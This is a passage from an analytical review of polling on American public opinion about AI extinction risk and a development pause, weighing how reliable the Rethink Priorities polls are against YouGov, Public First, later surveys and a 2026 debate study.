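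Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did not cite the polls in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, though the polls would have supported their argument that warnings about extinction do little to mobilise the public. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

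Trippenbach and colleagues reached this conclusion from their own data, though it is close to what Elsey and Moss had expected in 2023. They cited a 2024 study that Elsey co-wrote as evidence that experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely. That study was a separate survey, so citing it doesn't count as a use of the 2023 polls.

### Journalists and lawmakers

A web search for press coverage of the two polls found none. This may be partly because Rethink Priorities issued its press release more than five months after the April poll and almost four months after the June one.

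The Hill reported AIPI's first poll soon after the fieldwork and quoted the group's director, Daniel Colson, who said that Americans wanted policymakers to step in. The Hill also repeated AIPI's mistake of treating concern as belief, writing that 76% of voters "thought" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Elmore, although a campaigner, was more accurate and wrote that 76% "worry".

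None of the known citations comes from a lawmaker or an official body. But they were not found through a systematic search of hearings and government documents, so someone in government may have used the polls in a way not recorded here.

When lawmakers later considered versions of a pause, advocates could cite newer figures. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a pause proposal in Congress. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of data centres. He called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", a broader objection than Clare's, which was mainly to the politics.

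## Do these polls show informed public opinion?

Elsey and Moss recorded real reactions to questions that most respondents had probably thought about very little. Support for a pause and for regulation looks fairly solid, because other pollsters found a similar balance with different wording, and again months later. Respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction are much less reliable. Few respondents would have raised the subject themselves, and it is hard to say what they would think after hearing the arguments at length.

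### Opinions made up on the spot

In April 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned against reading much into YouGov's first poll. If you ask people about a concept they know nothing about, the commenter wrote, "you will always get answers that don't reflect real belief". The commenter argued that such answers are easily swayed and don't affect how people vote or which elites they trust. Another commenter, responding to *46% of Americans are concerned about extinction*, a post about the same poll on the rationality forum LessWrong, wrote that the public had no opinions on extinction from AI yet, so any result would "entirely depend on framing".

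Both were criticising YouGov, but the objection applies equally to Elsey and Moss's polls. Elsey and Moss themselves warned of pseudo-opinions and said it would take significant work to ensure that their questions drew out "meaningful attitudes".

One person who replied to the Forum critic largely agreed, adding that most people have no "real beliefs" on most topics, but thought the results still showed that the public would be very worried if AI became more prominent. Another commenter, speaking for Rethink Priorities, said that the think tank had studied polling on little-known issues and believed there were good methods for it, but that YouGov hadn't used them very well. The commenter didn't name the methods.

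Most Americans had heard of AI in 2023, but many knew little about it. In a Northeastern University (2023) survey of 1,001 people, 59% had heard or read a little about AI and 38% a lot. Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) found that 47% of adults said they knew a little about AI and 12% had never heard of it. As late as August 2025, a national survey found that 86% of adults knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but far fewer understood how they work (Mishra, 2026, *How do people think AI works?*).

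Only 4% of Elsey and Moss's respondents said they didn't know whether they supported a pause. People on Prolific may know more about technology than average. The respondents had also read a short account of both sides just before answering, and some were probably reacting to a sentence in it.

Still, respondents' policy views were related to their other beliefs about AI. In the April data, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. People who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause. Those who expected good were also more likely to oppose regulation, but worry and belief in extinction had no robust link with views on regulation.

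This pattern suggests that many respondents applied a general feeling about AI to the policy in front of them, which is more than a pseudo-opinion but less than a considered view on the policy. Rethink Priorities found something similar in its 2025 Pulse survey. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement that put AI ethics ahead of more speculative harms. A habit of agreeing with everything can't explain this result, because the same people tended to reject a statement in favour of speeding AI up. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public worries about many risks at once and doesn't take sides between them as campaigners sometimes do.

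Opinion on policy is also harder to sway than the critics thought. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause without presenting any arguments, support was between 56% and 58% in April, June and late August. In polls by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, listed by AI Impacts, 62% supported a federal AI agency and 27% opposed it in both March and September 2023. But totals can stay stable while people change their minds in opposite directions, which a pollster could detect only by polling the same people again.

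### One per cent, 15% or one in 30 million

The charge that people's answers are unstable is best supported for estimates of the chance of extinction, and AI Impacts made it specifically about the June poll. Elsey and Moss found a median estimate of 15% by 2100, while the consultancy Public First had found a median of 1% in March. AI Impacts notes that Public First gave people six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest. Public First also asked about a longer period, the next hundred years, so its median should if anything have been higher.

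The answer format probably explains much of the gap. An answer of 1% looks moderate when it is near the middle of a list, while 10 or 15 may seem low to someone choosing a number between 0 and 100.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found a far larger effect in a separate study. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the answers down, just as percentages may push them up, so there is no reason to treat the lower figure as the true one.

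AI Impacts argues that people's true estimates of the risk from AI must be much lower than 15%, because they see other risks as bigger. This argument gets stronger as the number of bigger threats grows, and in April, AI came last of five named threats. If someone puts AI at 15% and each of the other four at least as high, and treats the five as independent, the chance that none of them ends humanity by 2100 is at most 0.85⁵, or 44%. That person must therefore think extinction this century is more likely than not. Few Americans seem that gloomy, since only about half of YouGov's respondents in April thought humanity was even somewhat likely to end within a thousand years.

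The weak point is the assumption that individuals rank AI below all four other threats, since many people could have ranked it second.

AI Impacts also assumed that people have true estimates to find, though it qualified this with "insofar as they exist". Public First's results give reason to doubt that they do. Among people who put the risk below 1%, the most common explanation, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. That is a reason to rank AI below other threats, not to think its risk is tiny, so these people seem to have answered a question about probability as if it were about ranking. The public is more likely to have a rough order of threats in mind than a specific probability, whether 1% or 15%.

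### What comes to mind without a prompt

People can sincerely hold an opinion they rarely think about. AI Impacts noted that in 2023 fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue. In older surveys on its list, half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed in 2017 that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but AI came close to last in 2018 when the Centre for the Governance of AI asked people to compare 15 global risks.

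Open questions avoid this problem because the pollster doesn't mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI or something similar, such as robots, in December 2022, and 12% in April 2023. That month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be true, since people can be concerned about a threat that isn't among the first three they think of.

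In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question and compared their answers with those from a 2023 YouGov poll, in which people chose up to three threats from a list.

| Threat | Rethink Priorities, 2024: open question | YouGov, 2023: choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
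| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People nearly always gave three answers to the open question, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. The extra answers should have raised every figure in the open column, which makes AI's fall from 17% to 9% more telling. (The figure for nuclear weapons fell too, but many people simply wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately.) Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, but then find the threat plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly.

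### The reasons people gave

If respondents could explain their answers, that would be some evidence that they had thought about them. In August 2023, Moss and Sleegers published *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, their full study of people who rejected the statement. They recruited 1,101 new people on Prolific and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. They didn't weight the results to match the population.

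Besides the 36% who said other priorities mattered more and the 23% who rejected the idea of extinction from AI, 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason, including 7.9% who said both that AI was not yet a threat and that other priorities mattered more. Respondents also said that people would keep AI under control (8.8% of explanations) and that AI had benefits (8.8%).

Many of the people who objected were responding closely to what the CAIS statement says. Those who thought it unfair to put AI on the same level as nuclear war had clearly read the comparison and disagreed with it. Others drew on their own experience. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably, and another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Some gave reasons that Moss and Sleegers saw as misunderstandings, such as the belief that AI can only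 do what someone has programmed it to do, so people who had reasons for their views were not always well informed.

Moss and Sleegers warned that people may invent reasons afterwards for an answer they gave for some other reason. A bigger limitation for anyone citing the 59% who agreed is that Moss and Sleegers analysed only the comments of those who disagreed. They found supporters' comments generally less informative, since many just repeated that AI was a risk. The best evidence of reasoning therefore comes from the minority who disagreed, whom AI safety campaigners have the least reason to quote.

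### Who took part, and who paid

Weighting can't fully correct an opt-in panel. A commenter in the Forum thread gave a British example from Sturgis and Kuha (2022). YouGov's estimate of problem gambling was far higher than estimates based on random samples, presumably because people with a gambling problem often gamble online and are easier to reach there.

The commenter was criticising YouGov, and guessed that people who are comfortable online would worry more about AI because they understand it better. Elsey and Moss found signs of the opposite among their own respondents. Infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned, so a panel of heavy users would be more likely to understate concern. Their estimates barely changed when they adjusted for internet use. But all these respondents had joined Prolific, a paid survey site, and people who rarely go online but sign up for it may not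 be typical of infrequent internet users. Elsey and Moss's margins of error don't cover this kind of bias.

AI Impacts named Rethink Priorities, along with Public First and Data for Progress, in its remark about agendas. In its list of surveys, it also noted that Rethink Priorities might decide whether to release a survey depending on the results. Selective release is harder to check than slanted wording, because readers can see the questions in a published poll but can't see unpublished polls. In their June report, Elsey and Moss disclosed that they had asked three more questions about AI and were withholding them "for private analyses".

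Nothing suggests that the missing answers were inconvenient. Elsey and Moss published the low daily worry and AI's last place among the threats, which someone choosing results to alarm people would have had good reason to hold back. They also found less support for a pause than YouGov did. They could still have released results selectively, which is a good reason to check their findings against other pollsters' but not to dismiss them.

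### What later polls found

The worry question gives the best view of change over time because Rethink Priorities has asked it repeatedly. Its Pulse survey of about 5,600 adults, conducted from February to April 2025, found that 56% worried only a little or not at all, down from 72% in April 2023. An American chosen at random in 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. Most of the increase came before the first Pulse survey in mid-2024. The same comparison between the two Pulse surveys gave 51%, and Rethink Priorities thought that worry might be levelling off.

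Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% supported it, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The 16-point difference from Elsey and Moss's 51% does not show that support had risen, because the two polls used different questions and methods. Verasight asked about AI systems that can "outperform humans at most tasks", and its pause would last only until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the idea and gave no opposing view. It also recruited people differently, partly by contacting random addresses and phone numbers. The result shows that a pause still appealed to many people two years later, at least when the pollster presented only one side.

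The share of respondents who named AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's open question also rose, from 7% to 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had only 300 respondents, so the step from 12% to 15% in April 2024 could be chance, but the overall rise is too large for that. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own, though it is confident that awareness is rising.

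Concern did not rise in the same way when people were asked about it directly. In YouGov's polls, the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives later YouGov figures of 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. So far, these results count against the Forum thread's prediction that the public would become very worried once AI was more prominent.

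Later polling gives more support to the critic who said such answers don't affect votes. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% held the first view without putting AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else, so the belief made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a leading political issue.

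AI could have been third on many people's lists, so "don't care" is too strong. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, warned that opinion can change abruptly when a theoretical danger becomes real. He compared AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

### After hearing the arguments

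Elsey and Moss gave respondents a sentence or so from each side before asking about a pause. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested something closer to a real debate. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

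Participants were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it. Agreement with the CAIS statement was 93% beforehand, so it had little room to grow, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

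The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence in their answers rose more than other groups' did. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits the critics' view that people new to the subject are easy to sway, but groups this small provide only weak evidence.

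Kestin and Soares's study provides very little evidence about what the American public would conclude. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and began with far higher estimates than Elsey and Moss's respondents gave. The main speaker argued for one side and co-wrote the study. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt expected to, and there was no comparison group who answered twice without attending. A fairer test would recruit people at random and have them hear equally capable speakers on both sides.
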